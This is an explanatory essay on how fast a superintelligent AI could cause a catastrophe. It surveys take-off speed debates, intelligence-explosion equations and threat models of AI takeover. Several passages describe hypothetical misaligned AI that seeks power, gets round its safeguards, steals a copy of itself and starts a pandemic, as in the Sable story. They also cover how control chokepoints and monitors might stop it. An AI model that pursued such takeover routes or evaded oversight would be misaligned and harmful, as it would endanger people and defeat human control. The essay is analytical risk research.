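# Could a superintelligent AI cause a catastrophe soon after it arrives? Rapid take-off, physical limits and the case for gradual growth

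## The question and the main claims

AI take-off is the hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers on AI risk disagree about how long that period would last and how soon afterwards the AI could do irreversible harm. Some expect that an AI far more capable than people could destroy or overpower humanity within days or weeks of arriving. Others argue that the need for experiments, missing information and factories, along with institutions and rivals, would slow it down for years, and that capabilities will grow gradually in any case.

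The speed of take-off matters in practice largely because a fast one gives little warning. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes a slow take-off as one that leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and to involve governments, so nobody has to solve every problem beforehand. The outcome would also depend on the usual messy political and economic competition.

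### Four terms

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program on a phone already far exceeds its owner, but only at chess. Superintelligence is a higher bar than most forecasts of "human-level" AI use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists thresholds ranging from systems that do most economically valuable work as well as people do to systems that match or exceed the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. People who disagree about what happens when advanced AI arrives may be assuming different thresholds.

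An AI takes catastrophic action if it kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control from humans. Permanently taking control is more like a burglar changing the locks and keeping the owner out for good than emptying the house, which the owner can recover from.

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from matching human ability to far exceeding it. Here, a take-off is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes take-off speed from timelines, meaning how long it will be until advanced AI exists. A forecaster can think superintelligence is forty years away and still expect take-off to last a week.

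*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models take-off as the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, which takes 18 months at full speed. The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the medians of the group's published forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, which puts them on both sides of the line between fast and slow take-off. The 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so every forecast leaves at least a one-in-ten chance that take-off lasts more than three and a half years.

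An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Similarly, if a call centre pays staff for short calls, some will hang up on customers, because the pay scheme rewards something other than what the manager wanted. How likely misalignment is, and why, is a large subject of its own. The dispute about speed is over what a misaligned AI could do, and how soon, assuming that misalignment is possible.

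### Three speeds

People who argue about take-off often confuse three speeds. The first is how quickly AI's capability grows, meaning how quickly it gets better at intellectual work. The second is how quickly capability turns into power. Capability is what an AI can do if it has the means, and power is the means it actually controls, such as money, machines, passwords and people who follow its instructions. A brilliant engineer in a locked room without a telephone has a great deal of capability but very little power. The third is diffusion, or how quickly a technology spreads into use across the economy and government.

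Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is put to use and when it transforms society. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about AI that builds better AI, about superintelligence, and about the transformation that would follow. Both divisions mostly describe AI that people choose to use. The case that matters most for the question of catastrophe, an AI that gets hold of resources nobody meant it to have, does not fit well into either.

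The three speeds can combine in any way. In the table, "fast" means days to months and "slow" means years or longer.

| Capability grows | Capability turns into power | Society adopts AI | What that would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | Fast | An AI surges ahead in weeks while firms and armies hand it their systems, and it turns those systems against them |
| Fast | Fast | Slow | An AI overpowers people before most firms have begun to use it |
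| Fast | Slow | Fast | Everyone consults a superintelligence, but people still hold the factories, money and weapons |
| Fast | Slow | Slow | A superintelligence sits in a data centre, waiting for experiments, permits and customers |
| Slow | Fast | Fast | After years of steady progress, a new model spreads everywhere in months and soon controls what it runs |
| Slow | Fast | Slow | After years of steady progress, one AI seizes key systems in an economy that barely uses AI |
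| Slow | Slow | Fast | Each modest improvement reaches every office within months, and people stay in charge |
| Slow | Slow | Slow | AI spreads over decades, as electricity did |

An early catastrophe falls within the four rows where capability quickly turns into power. Slow adoption alone does not prevent it. The columns are related, however, because wide adoption gives an AI machines and access that it would otherwise have to acquire.

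### The fast claims

The idea of a runaway take-off goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), a paper on AI and law, quotes this phrase and the full definition. The definition includes no timescale, so it is consistent with an explosion that takes a week or one that takes fifty years. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and did not treat it mainly as a threat.

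Today "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI progress accelerates because AI does the work of improving AI. In a narrower version, the software intelligence explosion, better algorithms and data alone drive the acceleration, without additional chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that fully automating AI research could cause one.

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is the debate's word for a sudden surge in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky expected the surge to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He also expected it to be local, leaving one system far smarter than anything else around. He thought that system could then quickly deliver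 technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule.

Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* starts from an analogy with savings. Returns on a constant investment add up in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. If the owner reinvests the returns, growth depends on the sum already there, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking resembles the reinvesting owner, but with a chain of such processes feeding into one another. Yudkowsky concluded that such a chain should either die out quickly or grow explosively. Progress at a pace people could follow would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he thought unlikely. A reader objected below the post that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't show whether growth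 will be fast or slow. The objection seems correct about the equation, so the case for a take-off within weeks has to rest on evidence about the rate.

About ten days into that December, Yudkowsky stated a weaker version. He wrote that the core argument does not require a surge within one week and would still hold if the surge took two years. He thought the human calendar was a poor guide because a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, and he saw no reason why the process should happen to fall within that narrow window. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. By that point in the exchange, the danger depended on secrecy as well as speed,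 so the claim was partly about institutions.

In the typical scenario of those years, as *Foom & Doom 1* describes it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power. Present-day development looks different at least in its use of computing power, since chips, data centres and electricity are a leading laboratory's main input, according to *Agreements Have a Clock*.

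The best-known scale for take-off speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Much of what later writers call slow is moderate on this scale, which causes considerable confusion. Bostrom used the fast case to argue that a superintelligent system could turn its capability into power. As *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* reconstructs the argument, a take-off of days or even hours leaves existing technologies and institutions no time to impede the system, so it can gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. If the take-off lasts years, the claim that the system can gain this advantage loses its main support and needs another argument.

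### The slower views

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects change that is huge but continuous. In 2018 he measured take-off by how quickly world economic output doubles, and predicted that somewhat weaker AIs would change the world a great deal before the strongest ones existed. Continuous change can still be fast, so his view is less opposed to Yudkowsky's than it is often made out to be. Joseph Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a fast take-off can follow earlier trends, leave no single actor far ahead of the others, and be driven by something other than AI improving AI.

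The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) attribute the delay instead to diffusion, which they expect to take decades even if laboratory results keep improving quickly. Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that capabilities are growing rapidly but doubt the speed and scale of the effects. Williams shares much of their doubt, but concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument for it and that their strongest arguments give no reason to doubt the direction of change.

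Another group expects fast progress in software but slower progress in the physical world. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They expect progress to speed up most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Human deliberation would hardly speed up. To illustrate the effect, they imagine people living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

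*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses the same contrast to set a requirement for arguments that catastrophe could come quickly. In digital domains, an AI can search a large space of ideas and test each one quickly. Anyone whose scenario needs new physical inventions has to explain how the tests could finish in time and how the AI would get past chokepoints, which are steps that cannot go ahead without separate approval or physical access. People who reason this way may agree with Yudkowsky about how capability grows but disagree with him about how it turns into power. Their view is not necessarily reassuring, because a century of weapons research completed in ten years would still be alarming.

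### Where AI stands, and where the experts divide

In late 2026 no AI is superintelligent in the sense defined above, but progress is very fast. Williams reports that the length of software tasks AI systems complete with 50 per cent reliability has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months over the whole period since 2019. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The research organisation METR found that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably mostly because AI now helps to build AI.

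Older opinion surveys give only a rough idea of researchers' views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The typical respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent, as in earlier rounds since 2016. That is close to saying they do not know, and the survey predates the results of the past two years.

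Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used three language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI risk from episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation. The researchers then grouped the 216 chains that made causal arguments about existential risk under five questions. Fifty-six addressed "How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge?", of which 21 were optimistic and 35 pessimistic. Only the question of whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it had more, with 64.

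Other disagreements also turned out to depend on speed. Koçak and colleagues compared Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable. One of their root disagreements was whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four others depended on it. Across all the opposed pairs on existential risk, forecasts made up about a tenth of the premises but a quarter of the root disagreements, while factual claims made up 39 per cent of the premises and 19 per cent of the root disagreements.

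These counts cover only the arguments made by guests on one podcast, so they are weak evidence about experts in general. The content of the 21 optimistic chains is more informative. Ten rest on the claim that nobody can see a near-term path to superintelligence. That claim concerns whether and when such an AI arrives, and the podcast episodes end before most of the advances of 2026. Only about half a dozen chains appeal to bottlenecks, physical constraints or an AI's dependence on human infrastructure, which might still slow a superintelligence down once it exists.

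## The steps from a superintelligent AI to a catastrophe

Spoken arguments for an AI catastrophe often go straight from what the AI is like to what it does. One such argument came up 14 times in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied. In this argument, AI becomes vastly more capable and has goals that are incompatible with human survival. It seeks resources and its own survival because both help it achieve other goals. Most possible goals have no place for people, so the AI displaces them. The argument covers why the AI seeks resources but not how it gets them. Another argument, which came up six times, is that a vastly more intelligent being can predict and exploit a less intelligent one, so people could not control such an AI.

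The philosophy paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the step from seeking power to catastrophe as a premise that needs its own argument. Even if AIs with very different goals would all seek power, it does not follow that they would succeed, or that their success would be a disaster for humanity.

### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gives an explicit list of the steps in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. The list depends on distinguishing intelligence, knowledge and control. Luuk defines intelligence as skill at picking ideas that turn out to work, compared between systems with the same information and computing power. Knowledge is what a system can look up without running experiments or breaking in anywhere. Control is what it can do with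 its permissions, tools and physical access.

Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and writes an agent's real-world competence as IKC + KC + C. The first term covers new discoveries, which require all three. The second covers known procedures, which an agent of mediocre intelligence can follow if it has control. The third covers control alone, as when a leader of ordinary ability inherits an autocratic state. Without control the total is zero, however intelligent the agent. The formula is a way of accounting for these factors and has not been established by measurement.

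A lack of knowledge can hold back a great mind too. Luuk considers Archimedes Einstein's equal, but argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the experiments on light that prompted Einstein's theory.

For a catastrophe to follow fast, which here means within minutes to a couple of weeks, Luuk asks for the following:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
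2. It either has the knowledge it needs already or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest fast.
4. It turns the knowledge fast into control of something that can cause a catastrophe.
5. The knowledge and control together are enough to bring the catastrophe about.
6. It uses them at once.

This is close to Bostrom's standard for a fast take-off. An AI that took half a year to overpower humanity would be too slow to meet it, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

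The list also rests on the assumption that the AI keeps whatever it gains long enough to use it. That assumption can fail, such as when a bank cancels a stolen card. The conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary. Luuk allows that one could happen by accident, for example if an experiment set off a runaway process.

### Three routes

According to Luuk, the common stories about fast catastrophe follow three routes. In the first, something that can cause a catastrophe already exists, and only weak authorisation checks protect it. A hypothetical example is a weapons system that anyone with one stolen password could fire.

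The second route depends only on digital things, such as software flaws, computer networks and financial systems. The AI can run tests at computer speed, so it quickly fills gaps in its knowledge. It also gains control quickly, unless some step needs a second person or a physical key. Luuk accepts this route as the main exception to the case for slowness.

The last route requires a new physical technology, perhaps a pathogen or material. Each candidate must be made and tested, and in Luuk's simulation, waiting for experiments limited progress even when they were chosen perfectly. This route cannot be fast if the tests take months.

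The best-known recent story combines all three. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI called Sable. According to Kraus's review in Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Sable gets round its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. The theft is digital, the pandemic relies on existing laboratories, and the factories are a new physical technology.

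Because the pandemic lasts for years, the takeover as a whole is far from fast by Luuk's measure. Sable also starts the pandemic before becoming superintelligent, so the first catastrophe in the story does not need a superintelligence.

### A worked example

Suppose that the AI exists and intends harm, and that knowledge and control together would be enough. Three numbers then settle the chance of a fast catastrophe. Let k be the chance that the AI already has the knowledge, g the chance that it gains the knowledge fast if it does not, and c the chance that it then gains control fast. The chance of a fast catastrophe is

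(k + (1 − k) × g) × c

The values here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If k = 0.2, g = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the AI has the knowledge in time with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and multiplying by c gives 22 per cent. For a stronger AI with the same k, but with g and c both at 0.9, the result is 0.92 × 0.9, or about 83 per cent.

| Assumption | k | g | c | Fast catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
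| Weaker AI | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 22% |
| Better only at gaining control | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Better only at gaining knowledge | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 46% |
| Better at both | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 83% |
| Weaker AI, but all the knowledge already exists | 1 | – | 0.5 | 50% |

Two people could agree about every laboratory, password and launch procedure in the world and still give risk estimates 61 percentage points apart, because they have different AIs in mind. This probably explains much of the disagreement over fast catastrophe.

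Control (c) matters most in the formula because it multiplies everything else, so the result can never be higher than c. Some people think that published science already contains all that a superintelligence would need. They can set k to 1, but with c at 0.5 the result only rises to 50 per cent. Luuk likewise replies that if existing knowledge is enough, what matters then is how fast the AI can get control.

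The total risk is also higher than 22 per cent, because in some of the remaining 78 per cent of cases the AI succeeds after months or years.

### Is the answer assumed at the start?

Critics suspect that people who expect doom get their figure of 0.9 from their definitions. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of theorising about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings" without precise definitions or testable predictions. The three critics founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. Their best point is that power comes in degrees. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and the critics expect AIs to spend time in the same middle range.

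Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence is not a single scale and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better technology. On this view, an AI's capability first turns into power, and that power then leads to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step, while people who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent it and so try to give powerful AI good aims.

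Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break power down further. A system's power depends on its capability, how independently it acts, the resources it can use, the decisions people have delegated to it, how it works with other systems, and the safeguards around it. The same model might describe a bank transfer in one setting and carry it out in another. They add that a model without tools can still affect the world through people who follow its advice.

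The critics are right that the argument is empty if a superintelligence is defined as an AI that achieves whatever it sets out to do, because its gaining control then follows from the definition. If a superintelligence is instead an AI that far exceeds the best experts at nearly all intellectual work, whether it would gain control is still an open question. According to Kraus, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis at the start of its story. Claude played a part in the recent proof of the hypothesis, and this gave it no control over anything. The example shows that intellectual ability does not always bring control, but it is only weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail to gain control, because that was not Claude's task.

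None of this shows that c is low. Persuasion, hacking and planning are intellectual work, so an AI far better than people at all of them would surely gain control more easily than a person could. A reader commenting on *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* argues that one person with one extraordinary skill changes little, but an AI might have all such skills at once and, with more computing power, could use them faster or many times over.

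Superintelligence does not imply the bolder claim that every sufficiently complex system has a fatal flaw and that the AI will find it. Luuk concedes that if this claim were true, limits on control would be futile and only the AI's goals would matter. But the AI has to find the flaw, obtain the information and access to exploit it, and finish before the defenders respond. Whether it can do so depends on the particular system, and engineers can investigate that in advance.

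In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Michael Nielsen (2023) offers a way to argue about whether a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without assuming it has godlike powers. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a device that destroys the world. The answer depends on physics and existing technology, not on AI. The question of whether a superintelligence could discover such a "recipe for ruin" arises only if one is plausible.

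Nielsen finds both worrying, but admits that a superintelligence might still know far too little to find a recipe. Something similar may have happened slowly about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved modern photosynthesis and released oxygen that very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. If a recipe exists that needs few resources, an AI would need very little control to use it. The right value for c therefore depends partly on physical facts that nobody knows.

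### Predicting the loss without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an argument that does not rely on any particular plan. A page on their book's website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, compares a superintelligence with Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays far better than they do. They would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it will win. They argue that a smarter AI's actions are likewise harder to predict, but that it is easier to predict that the AI will achieve its goal.

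It is possible to predict that a much stronger chess player will win without being able to predict the moves. The proposed explanation is that the rules of chess have far more consequences than any mind can work out, and the stronger player knows more of them. When a much stronger player makes a strange move, the opponent should therefore think less of their own position.

This is a good answer to the claim that a defeat is impossible unless someone can describe it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that a player can be dominant and still have weaknesses. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. Those losses would not lead anyone to bet on a human against AlphaZero.

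But people know that Stockfish wins at chess because they have watched it win, and no superintelligence has ever competed against humanity. The chess analogy also leaves out the disputed part of the problem. Both players start with the same pieces, know all the rules and need nobody's permission to move. In Luuk's terms, they start with equal control, so the stronger thinker wins. The result can change when the pieces are unequal. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, reports winning about 90 per cent of games against Stockfish when it started without its queen. Humanity starts with nearly all the control, and the analogy cannot show whether an AI could take it.

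The book, in another passage Kraus quotes, compares humanity facing a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. The modern army would certainly win, even if its officers were no cleverer than the cavalry's, because it has weapons that came from nearly two centuries of experiments and manufacturing. The comparison shows what a huge lead in technology can do, but not that an AI could get such a lead quickly.

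Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to think it could. Switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine might in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself within minutes. These are good reasons to raise g, at least where thinking is the slow part. They are weaker reasons to raise c, because a faster AI still has to wait for someone else's approval.

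### Why nobody can give a convincing plan

Sceptics often ask how exactly a superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe. Nielsen gives three reasons why a good answer is hard to find. A detailed, workable plan for killing everyone would be dangerous to publish. A convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, so the prediction would not come true. And if a human can work out the plan, it does not take a superintelligence to carry it out. These obstacles exist whether or not the danger is real, so the lack of a convincing plan is poor evidence either way.

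When authors do supply the detail, they also show where people could intervene. Kraus finds a chance to stop the AI at almost every step of the Sable story. Researchers could take it as a warning when the model starts to think in a language they cannot read. The company and the biology laboratories could guard their files better. Cheap AI models could check a stronger model's messages for signs of plotting. Kraus also finds it implausible that people with AI this capable would do no real safety testing and never suspect an AI of causing the plague.

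Yudkowsky and Soares could repeat the chess argument and answer that a cleverer AI would take a different path. That is a fair defence, but it makes the story an illustration, so the conclusion needs a separate argument.

Nielsen's reasons justify keeping quiet about how to make a pathogen, but not being vague about how many people must approve the use of a weapon or how long a stolen password would keep working. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss routes to catastrophe at length in terms of conditions and safeguards, without describing any method of attack.

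### When multiplying misleads

Yudkowsky distrusts estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, and *Multiple stage fallacy* explains why with an example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 1.6 per cent. By late March Trump had passed four of them, which probably meant he was a stronger candidate than he had looked at the start. Silver's numbers still implied at most a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 per cent.

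Yudkowsky adds that people avoid giving very high probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give an overall probability of only 11 per cent. The multiplication is exact as long as each number assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the mistake lies in the numbers people choose, and his advice never to reason this way goes too far.

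Pessimists can make the same mistake. In the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a character called Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things change once an AI is too powerful to correct, and that engineers will not get them all right on the first try. The other character, Simplicia, asks whether this is the same fallacy Doomimir has mocked elsewhere, since engineers who solve the first twenty problems are probably good enough to solve the next one.

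The steps to an AI catastrophe are almost certainly correlated, because the AI's capability affects several of them. An AI that gained the missing knowledge within a week is probably very capable, and so more likely to gain control as well. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be weak, with a 0.1 chance at each of the two fast steps, or strong, with a 0.9 chance at each, and keep k at 0.2. Averaging the chances first gives 0.5 for each step and a risk of 30 per cent. Calculating the cases separately gives 3 per cent for the weak AI and 83 per cent for the strong one, an average of 43 per cent. The objection is therefore correct here, because multiplying the averaged chances misses about a third of the risk.

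A single chain of steps can also leave out other paths to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if an analyst multiplies every factor together, one zero makes the whole estimated risk zero. Yet an AI that could not keep running could still cause a catastrophe if a single action had lasting effects. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accounts for alternatives by adding the probabilities of two paths to doom. Both paths start with the arrival of transformative AI and an AI takeover, then diverge.

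Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish five ways events involving AI could kill all or almost all humans. They classify these by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent. But humans intend the killing in three of the five, so those three add more to the danger from AI in general than to the danger that a superintelligence would quickly seize power.

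Adding up the probabilities of alternative routes to disaster can also mislead, because a long enough list can make disaster look nearly certain. The total is too high if the routes tend to fail together. Luuk's three routes all require the AI to gain control fast, so if it cannot, all three fail.

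## How fast AI could improve itself

Yudkowsky's savings analogy does not determine how fast take-off would be, because its rate of return can take any value. Economists and forecasters have since tried to estimate that rate for AI that does AI research.

### The feedback loop

A software intelligence explosion would work as a loop:

1. AIs do research on AI software, which means algorithms, training data and everything else in an AI apart from the chips.
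2. The research yields software that is more efficient or more capable.
3. On the same chips, the developer can now run more AI researchers, or faster or cleverer ones.
4. Those researchers go back to step 1.

AI could improve itself quickly because a company can put an improved AI to work almost at once, whereas better chips take time to manufacture. The AI workforce could also be enormous. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AIs need no more computing power to run than today's models. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) that those computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that a model produces on a task that would take a human researcher a working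 day.

People are still involved in AI development. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

A growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in their March 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. In the model, one AI writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AIs. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

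| Papers needed for each doubling | Time each doubling takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, ... | 2, 3, 4.5 months, ... | Progress fizzles out |
| 2, 4, 8, ... | 2, 2, 2 months, ... | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5, ... | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months, ... | Progress explodes |

Improvements get harder to find in every row, so progress explodes only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. In the bottom row, the doubling times add up to eight months, by which point the toy AIs would have doubled their efficiency infinitely many times.

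### The standard equation

Let A be some measure of an AI's capability. The usual equation for the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r

where dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time, k sets the overall speed, and r reflects how much a better AI helps with further improvement.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the equation to a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, technology improves at the rate

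dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The other two symbols describe why research slows down:

- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher β is, the more research each further percentage gain takes.

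Now suppose AIs do all the research, and A is their efficiency. The number of researchers is then the available compute multiplied by A. Substituting this for L, and holding compute fixed, turns Jones's equation into the standard one, with

r = 1 + λ − β

If r is below 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a definite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

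Each doubling of A is therefore faster than the one before if λ is larger than β, and slower if λ is smaller. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, r is 1.3 and each doubling takes about 81 per cent as long as the one before. With the same λ and β at 1.1, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. The equation will fail at some point before then, but it could still describe a long stretch of the AI's growth well.

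### Progress comes in rounds

In the standard equation, every tiny gain contributes instantly to the next. Real developers work in rounds, designing a model, training it and using it to help design another. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains. Ord proves that a singularity can happen only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and the gains add up without limit.

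For an AI to reach a singularity, its rounds of self-improvement must add up to a finite time, and rounds that shrink towards zero don't always do so. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on eventually add up to more than any number of years, while rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years. In an extreme comparison from Ord, an AI that multiplies its capability by 2^A in every round never reaches a singularity if its nth round takes 1/n years. An AI that gains only 1/n in its nth round reaches one if that round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter.

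A 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, shows why a minimum time per doubling matters. Suppose that AIs do all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, which is about as long as the longest training runs take today, the fourth doubling and every later one would take three months each.

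| Years since the start | Computer speed, no minimum | Computer speed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times |
| 6 | – | 8,192 times |

With the minimum, the singularity disappears, but speeds still double four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase, so ruling out infinite growth offers little reassurance. Ord points out that even if AI made research a constant ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

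Ord thinks a minimum time for each round of self-improvement is particularly likely. Some rounds last only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI better, so those gains would probably run out soon. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

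On this view, an intelligence explosion would go through four phases. At first, while humans do the research, capability grows exponentially. As AIs take over, each round of improvement takes less time, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided each round still multiplies capability by about the same factor. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

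It would be hard to tell, while AI was improving itself, whether growth was heading for a singularity. Suppose capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, then 20, then 30. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. A forecaster using the standard equation might nonetheless conclude from those three months that a singularity was coming. No finite run of data can show whether one is coming without assumptions about later growth. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which they can at least measure.

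### Estimating the returns to research

Forethought and Chan et al. also use the letter r, but for the ratio λ/β, called q here, instead of Ord's exponent. Both q and Ord's r pass 1 when λ equals β, but they otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, q is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3.

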